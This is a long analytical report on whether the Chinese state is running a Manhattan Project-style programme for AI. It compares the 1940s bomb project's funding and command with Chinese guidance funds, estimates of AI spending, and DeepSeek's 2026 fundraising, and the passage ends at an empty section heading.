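# Is China running a Manhattan Project for AI? Government and industry in Chinese and American AI

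## What the Manhattan Project was and what it would mean to repeat it

The Manhattan Project was the secret programme, run by the US Army from 1942 to 1946, that built the first atomic bombs. Its name has become shorthand for any large government effort to get a technology before a rival does. In American debates over artificial intelligence (AI), the name comes with a claim that the Chinese state is running a crash programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. People who believe this often argue that the United States needs its own programme.

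Officials, companies and analysts in Washington make the point with varying force. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI (quoted in Berg and Ho (2025), *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*). This call for a race implies that the US has a rival. Energy Secretary Chris Wright, whose department now runs an AI-for-science programme called the Genesis Mission, has also drawn parallels with the 1940s. *IV. The Project*, a chapter of Situational Awareness by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, forecasts that the Chinese Communist Party will launch "a formidable AGI effort" and that Washington will debate an AGI Manhattan Project around 2026 or 2027. *China Is Winning the AI Race With America’s Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (Burnham and Fixler, 2025), an article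 by two analysts at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, says China is already applying the project's lessons to AI. None of these statements amounts to a finding that such a programme exists.

The goal also needs defining, because some people describe it as AGI and others as superintelligence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) distinguishes systems that exceed people at most cognitive tasks, roughly what others call AGI, from "artificial superintelligence", which would substantially surpass humanity in every strategically relevant activity. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to frontier AI work. Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than the best people in nearly every field. A government might well want AGI for its factories and offices without planning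 to build superintelligence.

### How the project worked

Scientists who feared a German bomb had pressed for research since 1939, but the work stayed small until President Franklin Roosevelt gave it tentative approval in January 1942. The Army Corps of Engineers created the Manhattan Engineer District to carry it out, and General Leslie Groves took command that September. Roosevelt gave final approval for a bomb in December. The best short account of the project's finances is *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine 2009), a Congressional Research Service study.

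The early money came from discretionary funds that Roosevelt controlled. Vannevar Bush, who oversaw wartime science, wrote to him that it would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy" to defend the request before an appropriations committee. *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (2013), the historian Alex Wellerstein's warning against careless use of the analogy, quotes the letter. The Secretary of War discouraged members of Congress from asking questions or visiting sites. In February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department what Stine describes as essentially a blank cheque, and by Groves's account they did not know what they were buying. A small group of politicians eventually learned enough to get the money approved and keep their colleagues quiet. With so few people watching, the cost could rise from Bush's guess of $400 million to about $2 billion.

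The project also had a priority rating, AAA, that let it force its orders ahead of other buyers' orders. In early 1943 the government used its war powers to take the land of some 1,500 residents at Hanford, in Washington State, according to the National Park Service's *About Hanford*. At its peak in June 1944 the project employed around 125,000 people, nearly one American in a thousand, and most of them did not know what they were making.

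Private companies did much of the work. The government owned the plants, and contractors such as DuPont and Union Carbide operated them. The Department of Energy's *DuPont Company* describes terms very different from those of ordinary business. The government covered DuPont's costs and any losses, paid it a fee of one dollar and took all patent rights. DuPont accepted these terms even though its engineers had told Groves in November 1942 that regular plutonium production by 1945 was possible if every assumption proved favourable, but that the odds were poor. The company insisted on complete control of the design, construction and operation of the plutonium works. Groves welcomed this because it spared him the usual friction between university scientists and industrial engineers. DuPont left after the war, although Groves wanted it to stay.

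Nobody knew in 1942 which way of making bomb material would succeed, so the Army paid for several at once. Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, enriched uranium by three methods, while Hanford made plutonium. By Wellerstein's figures, these two sites took about 80 percent of the project's spending, and Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the weapons, took 4 percent. The project was mostly a construction programme, and every branch of it contributed to the same product.

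### What it cost

Stine sets the project beside Apollo, the programme that landed Americans on the Moon:

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo programme |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 1942–1946 (5 fiscal years) | 1960–1973 (14 fiscal years) |
| Cost at the time | $2.2 billion | $19.4 billion |
| Cost in 2008 dollars | $22 billion | $98 billion |
| Average per year, 2008 dollars | $4 billion | $7 billion |
| Share of federal spending, peak year | 1.0% | 2.2% |
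| Share of GDP, peak year | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Stine's comparison gives 1946 as the Manhattan Project's peak year, which looks wrong. A graph by Wellerstein in Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project* shows staff and monthly spending peaking around 1944. Her own percentages also favour the earlier date. If the same sum was 1 percent of federal spending and 0.4 percent of GDP, then federal spending was about 40 percent of GDP, which fits the war years much better than 1946. The 0.4 percent figure is still sound. For Apollo, Berg and Ho use 0.8 percent, but they count everything NASA did.

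Apollo matched the Manhattan Project in scale and clarity of purpose, and the government was the only customer for both. But Apollo was televised, which shows that a state can carry out an effort of this size in public.

### Six features

Six things marked the Manhattan Project, and each of them rules something out.

1. The state pays. DuPont's engineers thought the odds poor, and a prudent company would not have staked its own capital on them. A government can carry on with work that no investor would back. Where investors pay, they can also stop.
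2. The cost is a large share of GDP. Governments put some money into almost every promising technology. Federal energy research after the oil shocks of the 1970s, a serious programme by most standards, peaked at 0.1 percent of GDP.
3. There is one product. Stine's main reason for doubting that energy research could copy the bomb is that it had several goals, some of them in conflict. A budget spread over chips, hospital software and factory robots can be very large without being a project.
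4. There is one command. Groves could choose a contractor, settle a quarrel and keep several methods going at once. Rival laboratories that hide their results from one another are doing something else, even if they all want AGI.
5. The state owns the result. Washington held the patents, the plants and the bombs, so President Truman decided how to use them. A company that owns an AI model can sell it, publish it or withhold it.
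6. The work is secret and has first call on scarce inputs. For AI the scarcest input is compute: the chips, data centres and power that train and run the models. A programme with first call on compute leaves other users short. Apollo suggests that secrecy is the more dispensable half of this feature.

The list does not cover who does the work. A Manhattan Project can rely heavily on private firms, as the original did, so a contract between a government and an AI company is weak evidence either way. The contract's terms matter more, specifically who bears the loss, who gives the orders and who keeps the patents.

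Secrecy makes the claim about China harder to test, since public documents can never rule out a hidden programme, though they can make a large one seem unlikely. The Manhattan Project kept its purpose from most of Congress, but Soviet spies penetrated it deeply, and Wellerstein identifies many high-profile leaks that the Axis powers missed. A Chinese programme on that scale would have to buy chips, draw power and move researchers, all of which would leave traces.

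### The yardstick

Share of GDP is a better guide to how big a repeat would be than inflation-adjusted cost, because the American economy of the 1940s was much smaller than today's. TechRadar's *The AI boom is now consuming more money than Apollo* (2026) puts the cost of the whole Manhattan Project at roughly $36 billion in today's money, which a few large companies could now fund together.

The International Monetary Fund's projections of October 2025, as Kovalenko reports in *World’s largest economies in 2026 ranked by GDP*, put GDP in 2026 at $31.8 trillion for the United States and $20.7 trillion for China. At the peak share of 0.4 percent:

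- United States: 0.004 × $31.8 trillion ≈ $127 billion a year
- China: 0.004 × $20.7 trillion ≈ $83 billion a year

Berg and Ho did the same calculation for the United States in July 2025 and got about $122 billion. For China, it gives about 561 billion yuan a year, based on the official 2025 GDP of 140.19 trillion yuan reported in China Daily's *China's GDP surpasses 140t yuan for the first time* (2026).

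These are annual sums of government money in the peak year, so a fund announced as a ten-year total has to be divided by ten for comparison, and private investment doesn't count. The Chinese figure also depends on the exchange rate. At purchasing power parity, which allows for lower prices in China, the Chinese economy is larger than the American one by 11.7 trillion international dollars, according to Statistics Times' *Projected World GDP Ranking* (2026). So $83 billion buys more engineering labor and concrete in China than in America, but no more imported chips.

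### China's own precedent

China has already run a programme of this kind, known as "Two Bombs, One Satellite" (*liangdan yixing*), which produced nuclear weapons, ballistic missiles and a satellite. Mao Zedong's government decided to build a bomb in 1955 and carried on alone after the Soviet Union withdrew its help at the end of the decade. From 1962 a special commission under Premier Zhou Enlai directed the ministries, the military and the research institutes involved. China tested an atomic bomb in October 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in June 1967, and launched a satellite in April 1970. The state funded, commanded and owned the whole programme, and kept it secret. Unlike the Manhattan Project, the programme had several linked products, and it used no private contractors like DuPont because the state had taken over private industry in the 1950s.

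Chinese officials call this approach the whole-nation system (*juguo tizhi*), in which the state picks a goal and concentrates the country's resources on it. They have applied the term to Olympic sport as well as to weapons. Under Xi Jinping they have revived it as a "new-type" whole-nation system for core technologies, with a role for markets and companies. The phrase is common in Chinese policy, so its use in a document about AI is weak evidence of a Manhattan Project. In the 1960s, a commission could give orders and the state owned every laboratory, but whether the same is true of Chinese AI has to be established separately.

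### Two disputes over the analogy

Some scholars think that the comparison fails before anyone gets to China. Martin and Halina, in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, an essay that dates from about 2019, give five reasons:

- Physicists had worked out the science before 1942, whereas nobody understands the principles behind intelligence.
- The bomb was a tightly constrained engineering problem with an unmistakable test of success. Researchers don't even agree on how they would recognise AGI.
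- Refugees from Europe and wartime mobilisation had gathered the experts into one effort. AI researchers are scattered among competing businesses.
- No AI project had funding anywhere near the Manhattan Project's.
- Fear of a Nazi bomb gave the work an urgency that AI lacked.

The point about money no longer holds. TechRadar notes that AI spending has since exceeded the cost of both the Manhattan Project and Apollo, although most of it comes from private investors and so isn't evidence that a state is paying. The point about science has weakened too. Developers have made large gains by training models with more compute, without first settling what intelligence is, so a government now has something definite to buy. Berg and Ho estimate that by the end of 2027, a national project that pooled American compute could train a model with about 10,000 times the computation used for GPT-4, OpenAI's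 2023 model. Their calculation doesn't address whether a training run of that size would produce AGI.

The lack of a clear endpoint seems the more durable objection. Everyone at the first atomic test in July 1945 knew that the device had worked. A government that ordered its engineers to build AGI would first have to choose a definition, and might then argue for years over whether they had met it. Martin and Halina's point about scattered experts also still holds when companies compete, but they allow an exception for China, whose policy of fusing civilian and military research might already be bringing experts together.

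Burnham and Fixler agree that the Manhattan Project holds lessons for AI but say Washington has drawn the wrong ones. They argue that the bomb came out of decades of scientific culture and that the three-year project was only the last stage. They credit government money for basic science, openness among allies and America's ability to attract Europe's best physicists. They say China is now applying the lessons that matter, about talent and steady research funding, while America risks forgetting them. Martin and Halina also find that the physics and the physicists were in place before Groves arrived. If Burnham and Fixler are right about China, the popular claim that it is running a Manhattan Project for AI is doubtful. Long-term support for universities and researchers has no single product and no general in charge. Countries provide that support in the decades before a Manhattan Project,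 and it could put China ahead in AI without one.

The fear of a German bomb, which drove the Manhattan Project, turned out to be misplaced. German physicists explored the idea, but Germany never committed the resources or labour for a true production programme, and the Allies did not know this. Wellerstein writes that as the American effort grew, a largely unquestioned assumption took hold that the first bombs were meant to be used, whether or not the enemy had any, and the focus moved from Germany to Japan.

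## China's government investment funds and what they put into AI

The largest sums quoted for Chinese state spending on AI come from government guidance funds. A public body puts its own money into such a fund to attract other capital to industries the state favours. According to Wang's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, these funds have collected commitments of 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion) over two decades, about thirty times the cost of the Manhattan Project at today's prices. But these commitments are only promises to pay, and they cover every favoured industry, not just AI.

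### How a guidance fund works

A city government that wants an AI industry can set up a fund as a limited partnership. It announces a target size and puts in part of the money from taxes and land sales. Outside investors, the limited partners, supply the rest. Officials call this outside money "social capital", but it often comes from state-owned companies and state-run banks rather than private investors.

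Accounts differ on what share of the money the sponsoring government provides. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) says that it provides the majority. *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (Acharya and Arnold, 2019), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a small public pledge and a much larger sum from other investors. The government commonly contributes 20 to 30 percent from its budget. Many of the outside investors also belong to the state, so the disagreement matters less than it seems to.

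A general partner then decides where the money goes. Sometimes a government agency takes this role and keeps a veto over investments, and sometimes the sponsor hires a professional manager. Either way, the fund puts most of its money into smaller funds, which invest in companies or in further funds. Of the government money that Beraja and colleagues tracked, 73 percent went through such intermediate funds. Wang writes that the managers of national funds rarely invest directly and leave the choice to regional bodies and private venture capital firms, partly for their knowledge of the industry and partly to attract more capital. An official in Beijing who sets the priorities may therefore be several funds away from the person who picks the start-up.

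Local governments want local industry in return for their money, and many funds have rules that require or encourage them to invest near home. Officials like this because it helps the local economy and, in some cases, lets them enrich themselves. *Promise and pitfalls of government guidance funds in China*, a study in the China Quarterly, finds a gap between the funds' aims and their results. It attributes the gap to the conflicting goals of private investors who want profits, a central government with geopolitical ambitions and local leaders who want promotion. Nobody in this arrangement has the authority to settle such conflicts that General Groves had in the Manhattan Project.

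When an investment fails, the government usually takes most of the loss. Acharya and Arnold explain that government sponsors accept this risk, and give up part of the returns, to attract outside capital. The funds' managers, who are often government employees, gain little if a risky start-up succeeds and may suffer politically if it fails, so they have good reason to choose established companies and industrial parks. The US government also bore the loss under DuPont's Manhattan Project contract, but it got the patents and the plant, whereas a guidance fund gets shares in a company, often through intermediaries.

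### Why state money took over

Central and local governments set up the first of these funds in the early 2000s. Beraja and colleagues count an average of 238 new local government funds a year from 2013 to 2018, and about 115 a year since 2019. *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China* (Cheng, Xu and Yang, 2026) traces the shift towards state venture capital to a 2014 reform of China's Budget Law, which limited the subsidies that local governments could pay to companies but still let them buy shares. The boom began before Beijing named AI a strategic technology in 2017, so AI can't have been the reason for it.

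Foreign investors were leaving in the same years. Firms such as IDG and Goldman Sachs had financed the first generation of Chinese internet companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu. Deals with foreign participation fell from 54.8 percent of Chinese venture capital by value in 2018 to about 20 percent in 2023. Wang blames rising tension between China and the United States and says that President Biden's order of August 2023 sped up their departure. The order banned some American investments in Chinese AI, chips and quantum technology and required investors to report others. Many firms left or split off their Chinese businesses before it took effect in January 2025. But most of the fall came before August 2023, so the order can't explain most of it.

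Beijing itself drove away much private money. New asset-management rules in 2018 restricted the wealth-management products that had been the largest source of domestic private funding. In 2021 regulators fined Alibaba a record 18.2 billion yuan and then turned to other internet companies. They also opened a security investigation into the ride-hailing company DiDi as it listed in New York, and the company had to delist. Meanwhile, Chinese companies risked removal from US exchanges under American law because of a dispute over audits. Early investors had usually cashed out through New York listings, so they had less reason to invest once that route was in doubt.

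Venture fundraising fell in 2024 to its lowest level in almost a decade, and state-owned capital supplied 82 percent of the new money. Chen (2026), in *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips*, reports a similar trend across private equity, where state-affiliated investors supplied over 90 percent of committed capital in 2025, up from just under 79 percent in 2021. The state's share can rise without any increase in state spending when other investors leave the market, as they had here. The government helped to create the gap it was filling, and its growing share can be mistaken for a crash programme.

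President Xi Jinping has endorsed the approach. Chen reports that in July 2026 Xi called on financial firms to back small, young companies in "hard technology" and wait patiently for returns. This is sensible advice for venture capitalists, but the Manhattan Project took almost the opposite approach. In 1942 the US Army bought several enormous plants for a single weapon.

### Tracing the venture money

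Beraja and colleagues have produced the most careful count of what the funds put into AI. They found that government funds invested $184 billion in 9,623 AI firms between 2000 and 2023, in more than 20,000 transactions. They combined two commercial databases of venture deals with China's company register, which lists the shareholders of more than 80 million firms. Starting from 1,863 government funds with total capital of $912 billion, they traced shareholdings through up to four layers, linking over 90 percent of the money to companies that make or sell something. They identified the AI companies by searching the register's business descriptions for keywords.

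The definition of an AI firm is very broad. About 1.4 million Chinese companies match at least one of its keywords, which include "big data", "automation" and "robotics". Companies seeking state money also have a reason to put AI in their descriptions. The deal data come largely from public disclosures and investors, so they may over-represent large and successful deals. The figure is a solid record of where government venture money went, but much of that money probably went to companies that few people would call AI developers.

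In the same study, AI firms received 23 percent of the money that government funds invested and 21 percent of the money that private venture funds invested. If Beijing had been using its funds to run a Manhattan Project for AI, AI's share of government investment should have been much larger than its share of private investment. A small share of the government funds did invest only in AI. However, the data stop in 2023, before Beijing set up a national AI fund.

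### Research budgets

In 2018, US Air Force general VeraLinn Jamieson estimated that total Chinese spending on AI systems would reach at least $70 billion by 2020. She didn't say that this was all government money or all research spending, but commentators often compared it with the Pentagon's research budget. Acharya and Arnold asked whether public research spending on that scale was plausible.

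China's finance ministry publishes totals for research spending but not how much goes to AI. Acharya and Arnold therefore started with the 2018 totals, 64.9 billion yuan for basic research and 371.8 billion for applied research and development, and estimated AI's share from programmes that publish more detail. They put it at 1 to 3 percent of basic research, based on grants from the National Natural Science Foundation, and 3 to 10 percent of applied research and development, based on funding calls from the National Key R&D Programs. Their military estimate is much closer to guesswork. They took 308.8 billion yuan of science spending that the ministry hadn't itemised, supposed that all of it might be military and that 60 percent of it was research, and applied an AI share of 1 to 10 percent.

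Acharya and Arnold put the total between $2.0 billion and $8.4 billion, but they ask readers to take only the order of magnitude from it. They have low to moderate confidence that the government spent a few billion dollars on AI research in 2018, and more confidence that it didn't spend tens of billions. The estimate is now eight years old and predates the models that set off the present race, so we can't use it to determine what Beijing spends today. It does show that people can repeat a large figure without checking what it includes.

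Colvin, Liu and colleagues (2020) were stricter still in *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D*. They worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit that runs federally funded research centres. They counted only Chinese spending comparable to the US government's civilian AI research budget, which meant central government money for AI research that officials were likely to pay out. They found $138 million for 2018, of which they considered only the $32 million from the National Natural Science Foundation fully comparable.

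IDA's researchers call the $138 million a lower bound on China's spending on AI research. It covers the two programmes that publish their full portfolios, which account for only about a tenth of the $60 billion that Chinese governments spent on civilian research that year. The researchers declined to guess how much of the rest went to AI. CSET did guess, by assuming that the visible programmes were typical. That assumption and a looser test of what counts as AI explain most of the gap between IDA's estimate in the millions and CSET's in the billions.

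Colvin and colleagues also give an example of how the confusion starts. The city of Tianjin announced a $15 billion fund for the AI industry, and an American news report compared it unfavourably with US federal spending on AI research. But the money was to come from the city and its partners, the announcement didn't give an annual amount, the fund wasn't specifically for research, and it wasn't clear that anyone would spend the full sum.

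CSET's study estimated that Chinese guidance funds invested between $2 billion and $8 billion in AI in 2018, much less than their announced targets might suggest, and Acharya and Arnold suspected that the true figure was lower. They started with 48 funds that appeared to cover AI or other strategic technology, with combined targets of $628 billion. Guidance funds in general had reportedly raised no more than a third of their targets, which left at most $209 billion. If the funds invested a fifth of that each year, a fast pace, they spent about $40 billion in 2018 on everything from chips to new materials, with AI receiving only part of it.

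The later count by Beraja and colleagues suggests that the figure was higher. They find steady growth in AI investment from 2015, and if nearly all of the $184 billion came after that, the average would be about $20 billion a year. They traced actual shareholdings, which is much better evidence than a chain of assumptions about fund targets. But they also define AI companies much more broadly, and it's hard to say how much of the difference this explains.

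### The 2025 estimate

The highest annual figure for government spending on AI is Bank of America's mid-2025 forecast of up to 400 billion yuan ($56 billion) for that year, reported by Tech Wire Asia. This was part of a forecast 600 to 700 billion yuan ($84 billion to $98 billion) in total Chinese capital expenditure on AI, up to 48 percent more than in 2024, according to Fintech Hong Kong. Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets, which for AI means mostly data centres and chips.

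Another forecast for the same year is hard to reconcile with this one. Research led by Zhang Yu of Renmin University, cited in China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance*, forecast that the big technology companies and the three main telecoms operators would invest 490 billion yuan in AI. Adding the bank's 400 billion for the government gives 890 billion, well above the bank's own range. The two figures probably include some of the same money. The telecoms operators are state-owned, so one analyst can count their data centres as company spending and another as government spending.

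Comparisons of private investment alone, by contrast, understate China's investment in AI. Haag (2025), in *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies*, a Federal Reserve Board staff note, puts cumulative private AI investment in the United States at more than $470 billion from 2013 to 2024. He warns that private totals don't capture the state money that China's local governments spread through the economy.

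| Estimate | What it counts | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beraja and colleagues | Government venture funds' investments in AI firms, widely defined | 2000–2023 | $184 billion in all |
| Acharya and Arnold | Public AI research, civilian and military | 2018 | $2.0–8.4 billion |
| Acharya and Arnold | Guidance funds' investments in AI businesses | 2018 | $2–8 billion at most |
| Colvin and colleagues | Civilian AI research comparable with US federal figures | 2018 | $138 million at least |
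| Bank of America, in Tech Wire Asia | Government capital expenditure on AI | 2025 | Up to $56 billion |

Adding these figures together would be a mistake. If a guidance fund buys shares in a data-centre company and the company spends the proceeds on chips, the same yuan are counted once as equity investment and again as capital expenditure. Equity also differs from a research grant because the investor may get the money back.

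### Against the yardstick

For China, the yardstick of 0.4 percent of GDP comes to about $83 billion, or 561 billion yuan, a year. The estimates compare as follows:

- Venture money, averaged over the whole period: $184 billion ÷ 24 years ≈ $7.7 billion a year, about 9 percent of the yardstick.
- Venture money, if all of it came in the nine years from 2015 to 2023: $184 billion ÷ 9 ≈ $20 billion a year, about a quarter.
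- Government capital expenditure in 2025: 400 billion ÷ 140.19 trillion yuan ≈ 0.29 percent of GDP, about seven-tenths.

China's economy was smaller before 2023, so the threshold for venture money to match the Manhattan Project's scale should be somewhat lower. Even so, the funds that American accounts of Chinese AI policy focus on most never came close to it.

The capital expenditure figure, at 0.29 percent of GDP, represents a serious national effort. However, it is the top of a forecast range, not a record of government spending, and it may well include spending by state-owned companies that build data centres to sell computing to customers. It is still better support than the guidance funds for the claim that China is spending on a Manhattan scale, but proponents of that claim would also have to show that the data centres serve a common purpose.

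### What Beijing announced in 2025

In January 2025, days after Washington tightened its controls on chip exports, two Chinese ministries set up the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund with 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion). The fund invests in young companies across the AI supply chain, from computing and data to applications, with an emphasis on self-driving vehicles and "embodied intelligence", which mostly means robots. It has since taken a stake in DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese AI laboratory. If the fund spent everything in one year, its spending would equal about 11 percent of the yardstick. Over ten years, it would average about 1 percent a year. The emphasis on robots and cars also suggests that the fund's purpose is not AGI.

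In March, Beijing announced a much larger sum, for a national venture capital guidance fund. Haag puts it at about $138 billion over 20 years, for AI and quantum technology. Spread evenly, that is $6.9 billion a year, a twelfth of the yardstick even if AI got all of it. When the fund opened, its size was given as 100 billion yuan, or $14 billion. Wang describes three regional sub-funds, for the areas around Beijing, Shanghai and the southern cities near Hong Kong, each with registered capital of roughly 30 to 47 billion yuan. Together they have signed more than 25 deals in AI, biopharmaceuticals, quantum technology and chips. The tenfold gap between the announcement and the launch fits a pattern Acharya and Arnold had noticed years earlier. Officials quote a total that assumes other investors will match the public money several times over. By early 2020, guidance funds of all kinds had targets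 of 11 trillion yuan and had raised 4.76 trillion.

State banks also promised to lend to AI companies in 2025, and China Banking News lists bank credit among the main sources of AI finance that year. A lending pledge is further from public spending than a fund announcement is, because the bank still has to find borrowers and the borrowers have to repay. The subsidy in cheap credit is only the difference between the bank's rate and the rate the company would otherwise pay, plus any losses on bad loans. In July 2026, Caixin Global's *America risks an AI bubble while China risks falling behind* (2026) was still calling on the state to mobilise its financial resources and bring in bank credit to fund AI infrastructure. It would be strange for a leading Chinese business publication to carry that call if a financial programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project were already running.

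### Waste, results and the bubble

There is plenty of evidence of waste. Haag cites Chinese reports from March 2025 that up to 80 percent of the country's newly built computing resources stood idle. Officials and companies looking for somewhere to invest during the property slump had built data centres that didn't meet industry standards, often in rural areas where power was cheap but connections were too slow for the services customers wanted. Wang notes that investors in China compare the start-up market to a children's game in which players pass a flower around until a drum stops. Each investor hopes to sell an overvalued company to the next before the money runs out. Pessimists also point to roughly 80,000 AI companies that closed or deregistered within two years, but that is only about 6 percent of China's AI firms if the count uses a definition similar to the one that yields a total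 of 1.4 million.

State money has also put off some fund managers. *Do China's Venture Capital and Private Equity Firms Welcome State Investment?*, a brief from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, reports that the average fund manager would give up nearly $70 million in potential investment to avoid capital with government links, and that the best-performing private firms dislike such capital most.

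The government funds' results are better than this record suggests. Beraja and colleagues compared how much software AI companies produced before and after investment. At the time of investment, companies chosen by private funds had produced on average three times as much software as those chosen by government funds. But by the end of 2023, the government-backed companies had increased their output by around 500 percent, faster than the privately backed ones. About 71 percent of the 4,115 firms that received both kinds of money got the government's first. Private investors were especially likely to follow when a government fund had chosen the company directly, which suggests they treated the choice as useful information.

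It's easier to grow quickly from a low base, and the privately backed companies still produced more software in total. The number of software products is also a poor measure of quality, and it doesn't show whether any of them brought AGI closer. Private investors may have followed the government because it was good at spotting promising companies or because they valued political connections, and Beraja and colleagues can't rule out the second explanation. SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a summary of the study, says it's still unclear whether the returns justify the cost. Still, a system that simply wasted money wouldn't produce these growth rates.

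Wang responds to talk of a bubble by arguing that overinvestment is how Beijing builds industries. It used state capital the same way for solar panels and electric cars. Local governments backed far more companies than the market needed, prices collapsed, and most of the companies failed. The survivors were big enough, and sold cheaply enough, to compete worldwide. On this view, the 80,000 closures are losses that come with the method.

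The solar precedent applies only partly to AI. Solar panels get cheaper as factories make more of them, and a province with enough money could buy the equipment to make them. Developers of the most capable AI models need advanced chips, which American export controls keep scarce, and spreading those chips among dozens of subsidised companies leaves each with too few. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) argues that China's industrial policy will help its AI companies on the whole, mainly through talent, research, applications and subsidised computing. It also criticises the inefficient allocation of chips and says even massive state support is unlikely to overcome the shortage easily. The approach used for solar looks much more promising for robots and factory software than for a race to AGI.

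Other observers worry that China is spending too little. The Reuters column *China’s slim AI budgets are self-reinforcing* warns that China may not invest enough to make breakthroughs at the frontier. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes narrower Chinese investments in manufacturing and consumer products, made partly to avoid a bubble. Both groups may be right, because start-ups in a few fashionable fields can be overpriced while the country as a whole buys too little computing for the largest models.

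This pattern of spending roughly fits the account in Ding's (2022) *Techno-industrial Policy for New Infrastructure*, which treats AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity, whose value depends on improvements across many industries. Ding finds that China's AI policy departs from the usual picture of Chinese industrial policy, in which the state picks a few national champions and the military drives development. Backing thousands of companies makes sense for a government that wants AI in every hospital and factory, but a government trying to build a single machine before its rival does would be foolish to spread its money and chips so thinly.

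The guidance funds have only one of the Manhattan Project's six features, state funding, and they have it only in part because other investors also contribute. The wider government spending on data centres may come near the Manhattan Project's share of GDP, but neither the funds nor this spending is aimed at a single product or run under a single command.

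## DeepSeek: a private laboratory that took on state shareholders

The national AI fund's best-known investment is its stake in DeepSeek, a laboratory in Hangzhou. DeepSeek comes closer than most Chinese companies to what Washington fears, because its founder, Liang Wenfeng, says he wants to build AGI and several state-owned companies have bought shares. But Liang ran the laboratory for three years without outside investors, and he set the terms when he took the state's money.

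### A hedge fund's laboratory

Liang studied electronic engineering at Zhejiang University and began using machine learning to automate trading as a graduate student. By the end of 2017, High-Flyer, the hedge fund he founded, ran almost all its trading strategies on AI models. In July 2023 he set up DeepSeek to work on general AI, according to 鉅亨網's *AI界最強鯰魚！DeepSeek兩年衝出兆元身價 市場為何又開始懷疑？*. High-Flyer paid for it. Liang insisted from the start on taking no outside money and keeping all of his ownership, according to 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek增資 創辦人梁文鋒持股從1％飆至34％*.

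DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose language model, in December 2024 and R1, which works through a problem step by step before answering, in January 2025. Both were cheap and good enough to alarm American investors, many of whom had assumed that export controls would hold Chinese laboratories back.

Premier Li Qiang hosted Liang at a meeting of experts that January, and Xi Jinping hosted him at a gathering of business leaders in February. Two state investors, the China Investment Corporation and the National Social Security Fund, also approached DeepSeek that month, according to a report by the technology news site The Information, cited in Euro2day's *H Αlibaba εξετάζει επένδυση στην DeepSeek*. DeepSeek was then considering raising outside money to buy chips and servers for its growing number of users. It took none for another 16 months, so the state's interest didn't amount to an order.

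By the spring of 2026 Liang had two reasons to change his mind, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne: computing capacity and better benefits for employees. Rivals had been hiring his researchers. Luo Fuli, who had worked on V3, left to lead AI at Xiaomi, and Guo Daya went to ByteDance. *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote*, an article in the newsletter ciw.news, argues that these departures, not a shortage of compute, forced Liang to raise money. Researchers want share options, and a company can't price those until investors have valued it.

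That argument fits DeepSeek's first plan better than what happened. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* notes that the round under discussion in April was for at least $300 million at a valuation of $10 billion. A round that small would have been enough to price the options. Over the next six months DeepSeek raised more than $20 billion, and it's hard to see what a laboratory would spend that much on except compute. *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round*, in the state newspaper Global Times, calls computing power the central priority of the second round and mentions a large data centre that DeepSeek is building in Inner Mongolia.

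### The first round

Liang secured his position before any investors arrived. In late April he raised his direct stake in DeepSeek from 1 to 34 percent. He also controlled the partnership that held the rest, so he had all the votes.

Liang then had investors put their money into a limited partnership, Hangzhou Chengli, instead of into DeepSeek. His firm is the general partner, so it makes the partnership's decisions. The investors can't sell for five years and have no votes in DeepSeek, according to The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*, which cites The Information. The one exception was the national AI fund, which reportedly invested directly, with voting rights and freedom to sell. Reuters could not verify these terms.

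Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*, a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed people, says the fund invested about $150 million and had at one point planned to lead the round. Liang led it instead, with 20 billion yuan of his own money. The report doesn't explain why the fund's role shrank. Liang may have refused a larger state stake, or the fund may have disliked the price.

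DeepSeek has never announced the round, but filings by other companies allow a check on these accounts. Anhui Korrun, a listed luggage maker, disclosed that a fund it had joined paid 2.9 billion yuan for an indirect 0.8265 percent of DeepSeek, which values the whole company at about 351 billion yuan. The company register, as reported in 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026), gives Hangzhou Chengli 8.52 percent and the national AI fund about 0.28 percent. Combining the two:

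- National AI fund: 0.28 percent × 351 billion ≈ 1 billion yuan, or about $150 million.
- All outside investors: 8.8 percent × 351 billion ≈ 31 billion yuan.
- With Liang's 20 billion: about 51 billion yuan, or some $7.5 billion.

These results match the amounts the unnamed sources gave reporters, which makes the sources' other claims more believable. But the register doesn't cover the lock-up or the division of votes, so the sources are still the only evidence for those.

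Press reports date the round to April, June or July 2026. On 22 April The Information reported that DeepSeek had only recently started raising money. Korrun's filing says that investors had paid by 17 June and that Korrun learned on 15 July that the deal was complete, the same day the Chinese press reported that the new shareholders were in the register. June is the best single date because the money arrived then.

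### The second round

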